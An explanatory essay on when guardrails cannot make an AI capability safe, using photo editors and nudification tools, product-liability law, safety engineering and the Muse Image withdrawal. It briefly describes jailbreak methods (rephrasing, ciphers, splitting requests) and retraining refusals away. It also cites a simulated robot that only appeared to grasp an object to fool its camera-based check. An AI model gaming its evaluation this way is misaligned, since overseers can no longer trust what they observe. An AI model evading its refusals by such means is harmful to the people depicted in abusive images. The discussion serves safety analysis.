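# When guardrails cannot make an AI capability safe: deciding what should not be released

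## What guardrails do, and the choices a developer has before release

When a company finishes a new AI model or feature, it has to decide whether to offer it to the public, and on what terms. Companies usually add protective measures, called guardrails or safeguards, and then release the product. Sometimes a company holds the product back, and sometimes regulators, courts or customers object so strongly after a release that the company has to decide again. These decisions are difficult because better safeguards greatly reduce some harms but barely reduce those that come from the product's purpose.

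Photo editing is a convenient example because almost everyone has a use for it. A user uploads a picture of a person and types an instruction in ordinary language: change the background, repair the scratches on a wedding portrait, put my brother in 1980s clothes. Unless something prevents it, the same tool will also produce a fake nude of a colleague or show a politician at the scene of a fight. Such tools are now ordinary consumer software. The model described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) keeps people in reference photographs recognisable across new settings and several rounds of edits, and the company began rolling it out to ChatGPT users on every subscription tier the day it was announced. Two months later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people were making 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, though that count covers all images,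 not only edited photographs of people.

### Capability, product concept, deployment

A capability is something an AI model or system can do, such as realistically altering a photograph of a real person. A product concept is what a product or feature is for, including who uses it, on whom, and for what purpose. One capability can serve many concepts. For example, an app that restores family portraits may run on the same model as a nudification tool, which makes realistic nude or sexual images of an identifiable person from ordinary photographs. The two might differ only in their menus, built-in instructions and advertising.

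Deployment is a separate choice, covering who gets access, at what scale, and which settings are on by default. A company can change all of these without changing the model. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card (a developer's account of a model's risks and safeguards) describes a launch in which the company limited access to its video generator by invitation and restricted uploads of videos and of images showing a photorealistic person.

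Lawmakers also separate developing a capability from releasing or using it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on nudification tools to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its preamble leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. The ban applies to placing certain systems on the market, putting them into service, or using them for the prohibited purpose.

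The AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that the provider could have expected from ordinary human behaviour. A provider can write harmless instructions for a tool designed for a different use, so the design should also count as evidence of what the tool is for. If a "portrait studio" app has one large button that removes clothing, few people would rely on its instructions to judge its purpose.

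Harms divide in a similar way, into mitigable and built-in harm. Mitigable harm is harm that safeguards can reduce to a tolerable level while keeping the product useful. If the family photo editor sometimes returns a more revealing picture than the user asked for, its maker can retrain the model or screen the results without removing anything customers wanted. Built-in harm occurs when the product does what it is meant to do, so preventing the harm means giving up the product. Customers of a nudification tool want the same pictures that harm the people in them, so a filter that stopped every such picture would block everything the tool is sold to produce.

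### Where each guardrail acts

In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski use "guardrail" to mean a filter around a model, such as a keyword list or toxicity detector. More broadly, a guardrail is any measure added to stop or limit harmful use of a capability that remains in the system. The broader meaning suits release decisions better because a developer can act at many points, from preparing training data to handling a victim's complaint, and has different information at each.

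A developer can intervene first in the training data. A model learns to draw naked bodies mostly from pictures of them, so the developer can screen those pictures out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, points out that image generators trained on such pictures lend themselves to intimate deepfakes. Screening can rely only on the content of each training item, since there is no user or request yet. Where it succeeds, it comes close to removing a capability rather than guarding one. It seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. In the case of the photo editor, deleting images could not stop the model from putting a politician at a fight while still letting it put a grandmother in Venice.

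In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on selected examples) to turn down certain requests. The model keeps the skill, and whether it refuses depends on the words and pictures in the conversation. This is why people keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around the training by rephrasing a request, putting it in cipher or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Anyone who has the model's parameters can also train the refusals away. Ansari (2026) concluded in *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy of controls at the point of use, that fine-tuning removes the enforcement measures inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist.

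Classifiers are separate models that score a request, an upload or a finished image against a policy, so that the service can block whatever fails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check on the request before generation starts, followed by a monitor that assesses the text and any uploaded photograph, then the finished image before the user receives it. Assessing the text and photograph together helps because "make the fabric transparent" is harmless when the picture shows a lampshade but not when it shows a clothed woman. One check can also catch what another misses. In a test with 685 violating images, reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the request check caught 60 that the image check had missed. However, classifiers assess only words and pixels, which don't show whether the woman in a photograph agreed to the edit. *The Gradient of Generative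 AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) warned that filters may be unable to tell consensual content from non-consensual content.

Developers can limit who may use a tool based on facts about the customer, such as an employer, a research affiliation or a stated purpose. Once admitted, the customer can ask for anything the other guardrails let through, and Solaiman notes that the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor users who share a login or a screen. Rate limits, which cap how many outputs one user gets, slow down somebody who wants ten thousand fake portraits but don't stop somebody who wants only one.

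Age and identity checks use a document, a payment record or an age estimate from a selfie. They can keep children from using the tool and make an adult user traceable, which may deter some people. But they provide no information about the age or wishes of the person in the uploaded photograph. Bank-style identity checks suit large customers who rent computers for long training runs. They are harder to apply to requests to a finished model, which Ansari observes arrive in high volume and often from other programs.

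Monitoring looks at an account's history, so it can in principle detect a user who makes forty attempts on the same face, even if each attempt passed as harmless. The penalty is usually suspension. OpenAI says it uses automated tools and human reviewers to find patterns of suspected biological misuse of its image models, and suspends some of the accounts. By the time an account is suspended, the user may already have the pictures, and can often open another account. Suspensions can also affect people with good reasons for odd requests, such as researchers who test models for safety.

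The last resort is takedown after a report, which the European Union lists among possible safeguards as "notice and action". Because the process starts with a complaint, the person in the photograph can tell the service what they know, including that they never consented. But someone must first find the picture, and the service can delete only the copies it hosts. OpenAI adds metadata and invisible watermarks to its images, which help show that a picture came from an AI tool. However, people can sometimes remove these markers, and a fake nude is still humiliating even when it is labelled as fake.

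Most of these measures work only if the developer runs the service. Open weights are model parameters published for download, and the developer cannot recall them. Users run them on machines they choose, where the developer's classifiers, access limits and monitoring don't apply. Filtered training data offers more protection in that setting, because the model has less dangerous ability for a user to restore. A developer can also lose control of when the weights become public. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a period before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

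Residual risk is the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a rare failure can leave a large residual risk if the harm is grave. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must reduce risk through design where they can and through added controls where they cannot, until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure for "acceptable". A developer can measure part of the remaining risk. OpenAI, for example, found that 1.09% of prompts written to provoke violating images produced one that passed every check in the more precise of its two September models. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how often people make such requests in real use and what happens to the people depicted, neither of which a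 test set measures.

### Six choices, from the loosest to the strictest

A company with a finished photo editor can do any of the following.

1. Release it to everyone, with no measures against misuse.
2. Release it with safeguards, for instance classifiers on requests and results and a channel for complaints.
3. Restrict access, and give the full tool only to selected or verified users such as film studios.
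4. Withhold it for now, until some condition holds, such as a working check on consent.
5. Remove the capability, and sell an editor that can alter backgrounds and lighting but not bodies.
6. Abandon the concept, so that no version of the product appears.

A developer can restrict a release through "structured access", an idea that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to the researcher Toby Shevlane. The developer offers a capability through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), the developer of a hosted system can also update or shut down every copy with little disruption while the group of users is still small. Restricting access can itself count as a safeguard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *Global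 AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises, includes limiting access to vetted users and delaying the publication of weights among its examples of safety mitigations.

Restricting access is most appealing when a capability is dual-use, meaning that it has both valuable and seriously harmful uses. A model that finds flaws in software helps both people who repair programs and people who break into them, and a developer can at least try to give access only to those who repair them. It is much harder to decide who should qualify for a photo editor that half the population might want.

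The order of the list is rough in places. Removing a capability ranks as stricter than withholding the product because the developer gives the function up instead of postponing it. But removal may let the rest of the product go on sale, and customers may mind that less than waiting a year for the whole. Deleting the button for a function leaves the model able to perform it, so the developer has to filter the training data and retrain, or try "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress a particular ability. Researchers have applied unlearning to photorealistic nudity, among other things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such methods make models substantially safer but prevent some legitimate uses, and that the suppression is hard to make robust.

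Some companies have written down similar steps. The South Korean firm Naver's policy is to limit a model with an identified risk to authorised users or hold it back until further safety measures are in place, and not to deploy a high-risk model at all. Meta's policy distinguishes between not releasing a model and stopping its development. Such policies focus on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks and give less weight to intimate images made without consent, so they may offer little guidance to a team launching a photo editor.

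"This should not ship" can mean that the developer should withhold the product, remove a capability from it, or abandon the concept. A critic has to specify which, because each demand needs different evidence. A critic who wants the photo editor withheld is saying that its present safeguards are too weak and that better ones may come. One who wants body edits removed has to show that the harm comes from that function and that the developer can separate it from the rest. One who wants the concept abandoned has to show that serious harm would remain even if every safeguard worked.

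Developers face the same choices again after release. Under the AI Act, withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall takes back or disables a system that customers already have. In a relaunch, a developer brings back a contested product, or keeps selling it, after changing the safeguards. Elon Musk's company xAI did this with image editing in its chatbot Grok after restrictions in January 2026.

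### Better safeguards, or a different product

The central question is how a developer, regulator or court can tell, preferably in advance, whether a harmful product needs better safeguards or should not exist in its present form.

One view is that better safeguards can address most harms. On this view, altering photographs has countless harmless uses, and a developer owes the public reasonable precautions against the harmful ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written while the EU was still debating its nudification ban, applies a version of this view to legal liability. It says that providers should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems, as long as the providers take appropriate security and corrective measures and the systems do not explicitly facilitate sexualised deepfakes.

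Some products should not be built at all. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng et al., 2025) advises developers to ask, before any technical work, whether a model could harm people "regardless of if it fails or succeeds". One of its examples is a model that predicts prison terms, which its makers built for research with no plan to use it in courts. The playbook still says that best practice is not to pursue such a task, because the harm is foreseeable and a tool built to study sentencing can end up guiding it.

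Both answers have exceptions. The liability argument excludes systems that explicitly facilitate abuse, and most of the playbook is advice on reducing harm in systems that people will build anyway. The AI Act accommodates both. In the European Commission's text of Article 9, the risk-management duties cover only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. Article 5 deals separately with prohibited practices.

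## Removing a hazard or guarding against it: safety engineering and product liability

Engineers were choosing between removing a hazard and guarding against it long before AI models existed, and American courts have spent decades hearing cases about products that no guard could make safe. Both developed rules, though not for photo editors, for deciding whether a product needs a better safeguard or should be replaced by a different product.

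### Designing the hazard out

In June 1974 a cloud of flammable vapour exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, to make an ingredient of nylon. Trevor Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that plants of this type react only a little of the liquid on each pass and recirculate the rest. The plant therefore held a large stock of hot, pressurised liquid, which turned to vapour and spray when it leaked.

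Flixborough prompted Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, to write his 1978 article "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to The Chemical Engineer's profile *Trevor Kletz*. Designers usually identified the hazards in a plant and then added equipment to control them. Kletz wanted them to ask first whether the plant needed those hazards. He called this inherently safer design and defined it as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment", as quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*.

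Engineers now group the methods under four verbs: substitute, minimise, moderate and simplify. Kletz gives examples of several. If a waterworks adjusts the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid, nobody can overdose the water, because the excess gas won't dissolve. After methyl isocyanate leaked at Bhopal, India, in 1984, many companies drastically cut their stocks of such chemicals, which had been convenient to store but not essential. Operators can see the liquid level in a translucent plastic tank, so they don't have to rely on a gauge that might be broken.

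He prefers avoidance because added protection can fail in many ways. Someone or something has to turn on a water spray, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can take it down and forget to put it back. A material that doesn't burn has neither weakness. Extra equipment needs upkeep and gives people more chances to make mistakes. Workers also bypass guards that slow them down, for example by wedging fire doors open.

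AI guardrails have similar weaknesses. A classifier has to run on every request and needs retraining as users find new ways around it. Refusal training, like the insulation, can be removed.

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls", from elimination at the top through substitution, engineering controls and administrative controls to personal protective equipment. A workshop that uses a toxic solvent can, in the same order, stop using it, switch to a milder one, fit an extractor fan, limit the hours people spend near it, or hand out masks. The lower measures depend more on people doing the right thing every day.

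ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, sets out three steps in a fixed order. The designer first makes the machine itself as safe as possible, then adds guards and other protective measures against the remaining hazards, and finally tells users about any remaining risk. A warning cannot replace a guard that the designer could have fitted. The designer of a paper shredder might make the slot too narrow for a finger, fit a cover that cuts the power when opened, and print a warning to keep neckties away from the slot.

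The developer of a photo editor can follow the same steps by first training the model without nude images or limiting the feature to backgrounds, then adding classifiers, then publishing terms that forbid sexual edits of other people. The terms are the weakest measure because they reach only the user, and a warning does not help the woman in the photograph, who bears the risk.

Companies often skip the first step, removing the hazard, for commercial reasons. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating machine that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment while holding less of the dangerous liquid. Hardly anyone bought it for distillation, because the saving was small compared with the cost of a whole plant and project managers didn't want to risk a delay for it. A team about to launch an image editor may reason the same way, since adding a classifier takes far less time than retraining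 the model.

Engineers who use these methods assume that the product should be built. A safer plant at Flixborough would still have made the ingredient for nylon, and Kletz expressly did not propose banning plants with large stocks of hazardous material in his 1978 article. Petrol is a harder case because it is both useful and dangerous for the same reason, which is that it burns. Engineers can store less of it in better tanks, but they can't stop it burning without making it worthless. People accept the danger because they want what petrol does. An engineer can also establish that the harm of a nudification tool is built in, but whether such a product is worth having is a different kind of question, which American courts have had to consider.

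### When no safer design exists

US courts draw on the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is binding only if a court or legislature adopts it. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting that design made the product "not reasonably safe".

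The test compares two versions of one product. *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs* (Toke, 1996) describes how it worked in the draft. The injured person can rely on expert testimony and doesn't have to build a prototype. The alternative design must lower the product's overall risk, so a change that protects one group by exposing another to an equal danger doesn't count. Judges and juries can also consider the alternative's cost, durability, appearance and performance.

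Some products have no safer version that still does the job. Comment e to section 2(b) covers designs that are "manifestly unreasonable", meaning that they have low social utility and are very dangerous. Its example is an exploding cigar that sets a man's beard on fire. No alternative would offer "similar prank characteristics", because the prank depends on the explosion. A court that accepted this rule could still hold the maker liable because the cigar "should not have been marketed at all".

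Courts have hardly ever applied comment e of the Restatement, which allows a product's design to be found defective without proof of a safer alternative. In *Parish v. Icon Health & Fitness, Inc.* (2006), a man became quadriplegic after trying a back somersault on a trampoline. He offered no safer design and argued that nobody could use a backyard trampoline safely. The Iowa Supreme Court refused to apply comment e because about 14 million people used trampolines, roughly half of one percent of them were injured, and the benefits ranged from exercise to therapy for children with cystic fibrosis. The court quoted James Henderson, one of the Restatement's drafters, who thought that products bad enough for the exception would be "rare, probably non-existent".

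An older provision, comment k to Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, covers products that are worth having even though they are "quite incapable of being made safe" for their ordinary use. Its main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which quite often caused serious injury, but untreated rabies meant a dreadful death. Such a product is not defective if the seller prepares it properly and gives a proper warning.

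Neither the vaccine nor the cigar had a safer version that did the same job, so the difference between them is the benefit each offered. They also differed in who bore the risk. A patient bitten by a rabid dog accepted the vaccine's dangers in the hope of living. The cigar burned Jack for Robert's amusement, and Jack gained nothing from it.

*O'Brien v. Muskin* tested how far a court would go when a product fell between the two. In 1974 a 23-year-old man arrived uninvited at a house in New Jersey and dived into an above-ground pool with about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl floor and his head struck the bottom. A decal on the outside wall warned "DO NOT DIVE" in half-inch letters. The man's own expert knew of no above-ground pool with a different lining, and the maker's expert testified that slippery vinyl was safer because it let a diver's arms glide. The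 trial judge let the jury consider the warning but not the design.

In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a new trial on whether a swimming pool was defectively designed. The majority listed factors for weighing a product's risk against its utility, including its usefulness to the public, the likelihood and severity of injury, the availability of substitutes, and the maker's ability to remove the danger without spoiling the product. Because a safer alternative was only one consideration, a jury might find that the pool's risk outweighed its usefulness even if nobody could make the bottom of such a pool differently. The court did not itself find the pool defective.

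One justice would have shielded manufacturers from liability for any product that carried an adequate warning and had no known alternative. The majority replied that manufacturers could then protect themselves with a warning label, however many people their products killed or maimed. Terms of service that forbid abuse raise the same problem.

New Jersey's legislature narrowed the ruling four years later. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Exemptions from liability* (1987), a maker is not liable for a design if no practical and feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's intended function. A court can set that defence aside only on clear and convincing evidence of three things:

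- The product is egregiously unsafe or ultra-hazardous.
- Ordinary users can't be expected to know the risks, or the product threatens serious injury to other people.
- The product has little or no usefulness.

A state senate committee explained that it had "genuinely extraordinary cases" in mind, such as a deadly toy for young children or a product marketed for dangerous criminal activities.

Legislatures in two other states overrode similar court decisions within three years. Toke reports that Maryland's highest court held makers of "Saturday Night Specials", cheap handguns that are easy to hide, liable to the victims of criminals who used them. The court concluded that the main purpose of these guns was crime, and it told juries to identify them by features such as barrel length, concealability, price, accuracy and reliability. Louisiana's supreme court allowed liability for asbestos based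 on the nature of the material.

Toke wanted the Institute to delete the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, because a trial is a poor way to judge a whole category of products. Taking a category off the market affects jobs, prices and the choices of people who aren't in court, and a judge hears evidence from only two sides, while a legislature can hold hearings. This is a good argument for leaving the decision to legislators, as happened with the EU's ban on nudification tools, but it doesn't show that every product should be allowed on the market.

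### Two photo editors

Suppose someone uses a general photo editor to make a fake nude of a colleague. Under section 2(b), the colleague's lawyer could propose an alternative design, such as the same editor with a classifier that assesses the photograph and the instruction together, or with a model that was never trained to generate nudes. Either design would still let people edit wedding portraits and holiday backgrounds. Because the harm is mitigable, the dispute would be about cost, how many fake nudes the change would stop, and how many harmless edits it would block.

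The maker of a nudification app could truthfully say that no alternative design would prevent the harm without destroying the app's intended function. That is a defence under New Jersey's general rule. Oddly, the defence gets stronger the more completely a product depends on doing harm, and only the exception could defeat it. The app threatens people other than its users, and an advertisement about undressing classmates would come close to the committee's example of a product marketed for crime. The maker might answer that some adults edit pictures of themselves or of partners who agree. A court would then have to decide whether those uses amount to more than "little or no usefulness".

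Whether a reasonable alternative exists depends on how the court describes the product's function. If the app's function is to edit photographs, an editor that cannot be used to undress people is a reasonable alternative, and the maker should have sold that. If the function is to undress people in photographs, no alternative exists and the victim can rely only on comment e. The example in comment e is a toy gun that fires hard pellets. Softer ammunition would be a reasonable alternative unless realism matters so much to buyers that the court should compare the gun only with others that fire hard pellets. Sellers can influence how the court describes the function through what they build and advertise.

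These doctrines may not compensate the victim of a fake nude. They developed around bodily injury and property damage, as the title of section 402A suggests, and don't easily cover humiliation. They are more useful here for reasoning about whether a safer version of a product exists.

### A chatbot as a defective product

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. The companies argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service.

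In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of the claims proceed. It noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words and images as products, so nobody can bring a product claim over the message of a book. But the mother also alleged that the app's design was defective because it didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. The court treated the app as a product so far as her claims arose from those alleged defects. It also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

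Age checks, reporting tools and content filters are missing safeguards that a company can add while keeping the product. The human mannerisms, however, are a large part of why people use a companion app. A chatbot that never sounds like a person might be a reasonable alternative to Character.AI, or it might be a different product, just as a cigar that doesn't explode is a different product from the one Robert bought.

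The court had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, so it decided only that her case could proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered the design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, describes the ruling as part of a trend of courts examining how software functions, first in cases about social media addiction and now in cases about AI systems. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, but also that such lawsuits might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

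### Does a general-purpose model have a use?

Unlike a trampoline, which has one main use, a large AI model can tutor a child, draft a contract and help a fraudster write to pensioners, using much the same abilities. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that product rules can't handle this. He writes that liability "doesn't take score", so a company that has helped millions of people gets no credit when one injured person sues. Specialists in scams, biosecurity or employment each see the harm in their own field and ask for a restriction, while few people defend the benefits that would be lost to all those restrictions. Leicht accepts that current AI systems are products but argues that regulators should not base policy on that fact. He would rather regulate the companies and who controls data, computing power and models.

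Leicht is only partly right that product liability leaves out a product's benefits. A court that weighs risk against utility counts benefits when it decides whether a design is defective, and the New Jersey Supreme Court put usefulness "to the public as a whole" in the first factor on its list. Once the court has found a defect, the benefits no longer count, so the maker can't answer an injured person's claim by pointing to its satisfied customers. Still, Toke's doubts that a judge can work out the social value of handguns at trial support Leicht, because the value of a general-purpose language model will be harder to work out.

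Leicht also argues that product rules miss harms that build up across many products. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it, and a review of each before its release would have found little wrong. This gap matters less for a fake nude, because a single tool made the picture and that one picture harms an identifiable person.

Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that the usual approach of building a product, testing it and then deciding whether to sell it is poorly suited to AI. Developers can't yet test a finished AI reliably, because it may behave differently after release. As evidence, Korzekwa describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. An advanced system could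 also do serious damage during development, before any release decision.

These objections are strongest when they concern the model itself. A company that builds a feature on a model has to decide who will use the feature and for what, and it designs menus, writes instructions and buys advertising for that use. People can judge the feature without settling whether the model is good for the world. Removing an "undress" button from an app doesn't stop anyone from using the model as a maths tutor. Nor does anyone need to predict how the model will behave, because the harm occurs when the button works as intended.

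The maker of the underlying model may still share responsibility for the feature. In *Garcia* the court let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and taken a substantial part in building its models into the app. Under the rule the court applied, a company that supplies a sound component is liable only if it helps integrate the component and that integration makes the finished product defective.

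The reply is weaker for a chatbot with an empty text box. Nobody designed it for undressing people, and its menus and advertisements give little evidence of any particular use. Records of what people ask it to do and what it gives them are better evidence than its design.

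## How to tell a built-in harm from one that safeguards can reduce

Some critics want a company to drop a product however well it guards it. Their reasoning fits into four lines:

1. Some products harm someone when they work as intended.
2. With such a product, a guardrail that stops the harm also stops the product.
3. The harm outweighs the product's use.
4. So the company should not offer the product.

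The first premise alone is rarely enough to reject a product. A speed camera, for example, harms the drivers who are fined, and does so only when it works. A critic therefore has to establish the second and third premises for each product.

A policy proposal for the Council of Europe uses similar reasoning. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) designed a method for assessing AI projects. Their task included identifying uses that call for "pre-emptive measures" because they carry high risks that "cannot be mitigated". Project teams would start the risk analysis during planning, when it is easier to change course.

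### Objections to the premises

The first premise requires only that harm follows when everything goes to plan, so the user and the maker can share responsibility for it. Many people would still reject the premise because a tool does nothing until somebody uses it. On this view, the harm of a fake nude comes from whoever uploaded the classmate's photograph, just as the harm of a threatening letter comes from the writer and not the maker of the pen. But a pen has no particular job, whereas the maker of a nudification app chose what it would do. The political theorist Winner also argued in *The Whale and the Reactor* that things that look like mere instruments are "enduring frameworks of social and political action". Once every pupil in a school has a nudification app, the pupils can do something to one another that they couldn't do before.

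The second premise might fail if someone invented a more precise guardrail. Suppose a nudification app accepted only a live selfie and made pictures only of the face in it. Nobody could use it on a classmate. Adults who wanted nude pictures of themselves could still use it, but customers who wanted pictures of other people could not. Whether it was still the same product would depend on how many customers stayed, which sales and usage records could show. If 95 in every 100 left, the maker would have replaced the product with a much smaller one. If 60 in every 100 stayed, safeguards could reduce the harm after all, and the maker should have included the selfie check from the start.

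The third premise depends on a comparison that nobody can make precisely, because there is no agreed way to weigh one teenager's humiliation against the private enjoyment of many adults. Toke doubted that judges could weigh a whole category of products, and a company's managers are hardly better placed, because they have a financial interest in the answer. Some people add that others will build the product anyway, but that affects what a refusal would achieve, not whether the product is harmful.

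A rough comparison of harm and benefit is often enough. When a product disappears, its customers lose only the difference between it and the next best alternative. Someone who wants erotic pictures has plenty of alternatives, including pictures of adults who agreed to pose. The woman in the uploaded photograph may lose her reputation or her peace of mind, and she gets nothing in return. When the harm is grave and falls on outsiders, and the benefit is slight and easy to replace, people who disagree about the exact weights should still reach the same conclusion. It is much harder to show that the harm outweighs the benefit when the benefit is large. A critic who wanted every photo editor off the market would have to show that the harm from fake nudes outweighs the value of an enormous number of harmless pictures, and would probably fail.

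### Four questions

A developer or regulator can test a particular product by asking:

1. Does the harm occur when the product succeeds? It helps to imagine a satisfied customer and no malfunction, and then to look at everyone else affected.
2. If the developer removes the harmful outputs, is a useful product left? The answer should rest on what people do with the product, since almost anything has some conceivable good use.
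3. Does the harm fall on someone who never agreed? The agreement has to cover the use in question. A person who posts a beach photograph has agreed to let others look at it, which is not the same as agreeing to let them undress it.
4. Could a different design serve the same need? The description of the need should be one that customers would recognise, and it should not include the harm.

A harm is built in if the product causes it when working as intended and would have no use without the harmful outputs. Consent affects how much the harm counts. The company can determine whether it should rebuild the product or abandon it by looking for another design.

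The answers for two of the products discussed so far are fairly clear:

| Question | Dedicated nudification tool | General photo editor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm occur when the product succeeds? | Yes. The picture the customer wants is the one that does the harm. | Seldom. Most successful edits hurt nobody. |
| Is a useful product left without the harmful outputs? | Very little: pictures of the user, or of a partner who agrees. | Yes, nearly all of it. |
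| Does the harm fall on someone who never agreed? | Yes, on the person in the photograph. | Yes, when somebody misuses it. |
| Could a different design serve the same need? | Yes for erotic pictures in general, which can show invented people. No for a picture of one unwilling person. | Yes: the same editor with checks on requests and results. |

A general image editor and an app dedicated to fake nudes differ in how much of the product would remain if it couldn't make such pictures. Asking about consent doesn't distinguish them, because a fake nude is as bad for the person in it whichever product made it.

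The last answer for the nudification tool is split because "need" is ambiguous. A customer might say they need a picture of a particular colleague. No other design could grant that wish, but nobody is obliged to grant it. Whoever asks the question has to decide which wishes count as needs, and reasonable people will disagree about some of them.

Unfavourable answers to all four questions show that a harm is built in, but someone still has to weigh that harm against the product's usefulness. A tool that draws cruel caricatures of politicians, for example, resembles the nudification tool on all four questions. Its best work embarrasses somebody who never agreed to it, a version limited to flattering portraits would be useless, and a gentler design would not meet the need for ridicule. Most people in a democracy would still want to keep the caricature tool, because mocking the powerful is valuable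 and a politician can expect some of it.

### Should anyone build it?

The four questions take for granted that software of some kind is the answer. Baumer and Silberman (2011), in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, started one step earlier. They wrote for researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, and argued that the field should value reasons not to build a system as much as ideas for new ones. They proposed three questions:

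- Could an equally good low-tech or non-technological approach replace the technology? At a conference panel, someone had suggested mapping the warm and cool parts of a garden with temperature sensors to decide where to put the tomatoes. Gardeners have made that decision for centuries, and a neighbour's advice costs nothing.
- Does the technology cause more trouble than the situation it is meant to improve? Other researchers had designed a handheld device for taking notes in church. Worshippers worried that using it would disturb their "inner stillness".
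- Does the technology solve a version of the problem that suits a computer, and not the problem itself? A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol one. It leaves out the disposal of the battery, and it does little to suggest buying a bicycle instead.

Designers already knew that leaving out a feature can improve a product. Baumer and Silberman distinguished this from their own question, "whether the system should be built at all". In the list of six choices open to a developer, their question is about abandoning the concept rather than removing a capability.

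Their second question is hard for the maker of a nudification tool to answer, because the maker would have to name the situation that the tool improves. The question is easier to answer for photo-editing software. A skilled retoucher can repair a scratched wedding portrait by hand, but the work is slow and costs money, so the low-tech approach is not as good for most families.

Asking whether a low-tech substitute would work can also count against products that do little harm. Baumer and Silberman suggested that pencil, paper and a phone call might work as well as a "smart" grocery list. They may be right, but an unnecessary shopping app hurts hardly anyone. The lack of need for a product is a reason to abandon it only when the product could also cause harm. Their examples come mostly from environmental projects, where the harms are diffuse, and one of their closing recommendations is headed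 "Don't Stop Building". They wanted designers to explain why they had built something and to describe the alternatives they had dropped.

### Muse Image and the missing opt-in

Meta released Muse Image, an image model, as part of its chatbot, Meta AI, on 7 July 2026. One feature let users make a new picture from a public Instagram account's photographs by typing @ and the account's name. The launch announcement, quoted in MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026), suggested using the feature for an event invitation, a mock-up of a joint creative project or "a personalized graphic".

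The setting that allowed this was on by default, though Meta excluded private accounts and those of users under 18. Other account holders who objected had to find two switches in Instagram's settings, and MacRumors warned that some might not see them yet because Meta was still rolling them out. Turning the switches off did not remove pictures that people had already made, and neither did making the account private, according to Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026).

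Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. In an update to its launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta said it had intended "a useful creative tool" but the feature had "missed the mark". The model remained available. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) describes how it combines several reference images, including images of people, into one picture. Somebody who saves a photograph from a public account can presumably still upload it, so Meta removed a convenient way of using strangers' photographs but not the capability.

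Account holders would most likely not have known that someone had used their pictures, although reports conflict. Android Authority's *Meta just killed Instagram's controversial AI feature after user backlash* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to notify them. The best evidence is Instagram's own support page, which the same outlet had quoted five days earlier as telling users that "you will not be notified about content created using AI features at Meta". MacRumors also found an Instagram help page that said users would not be notified. Neither the updated version of Meta's launch post nor the original text, as Marketing Edge reprinted it, mentions notification. The original promised only "an easy setting to turn this feature off at any time".

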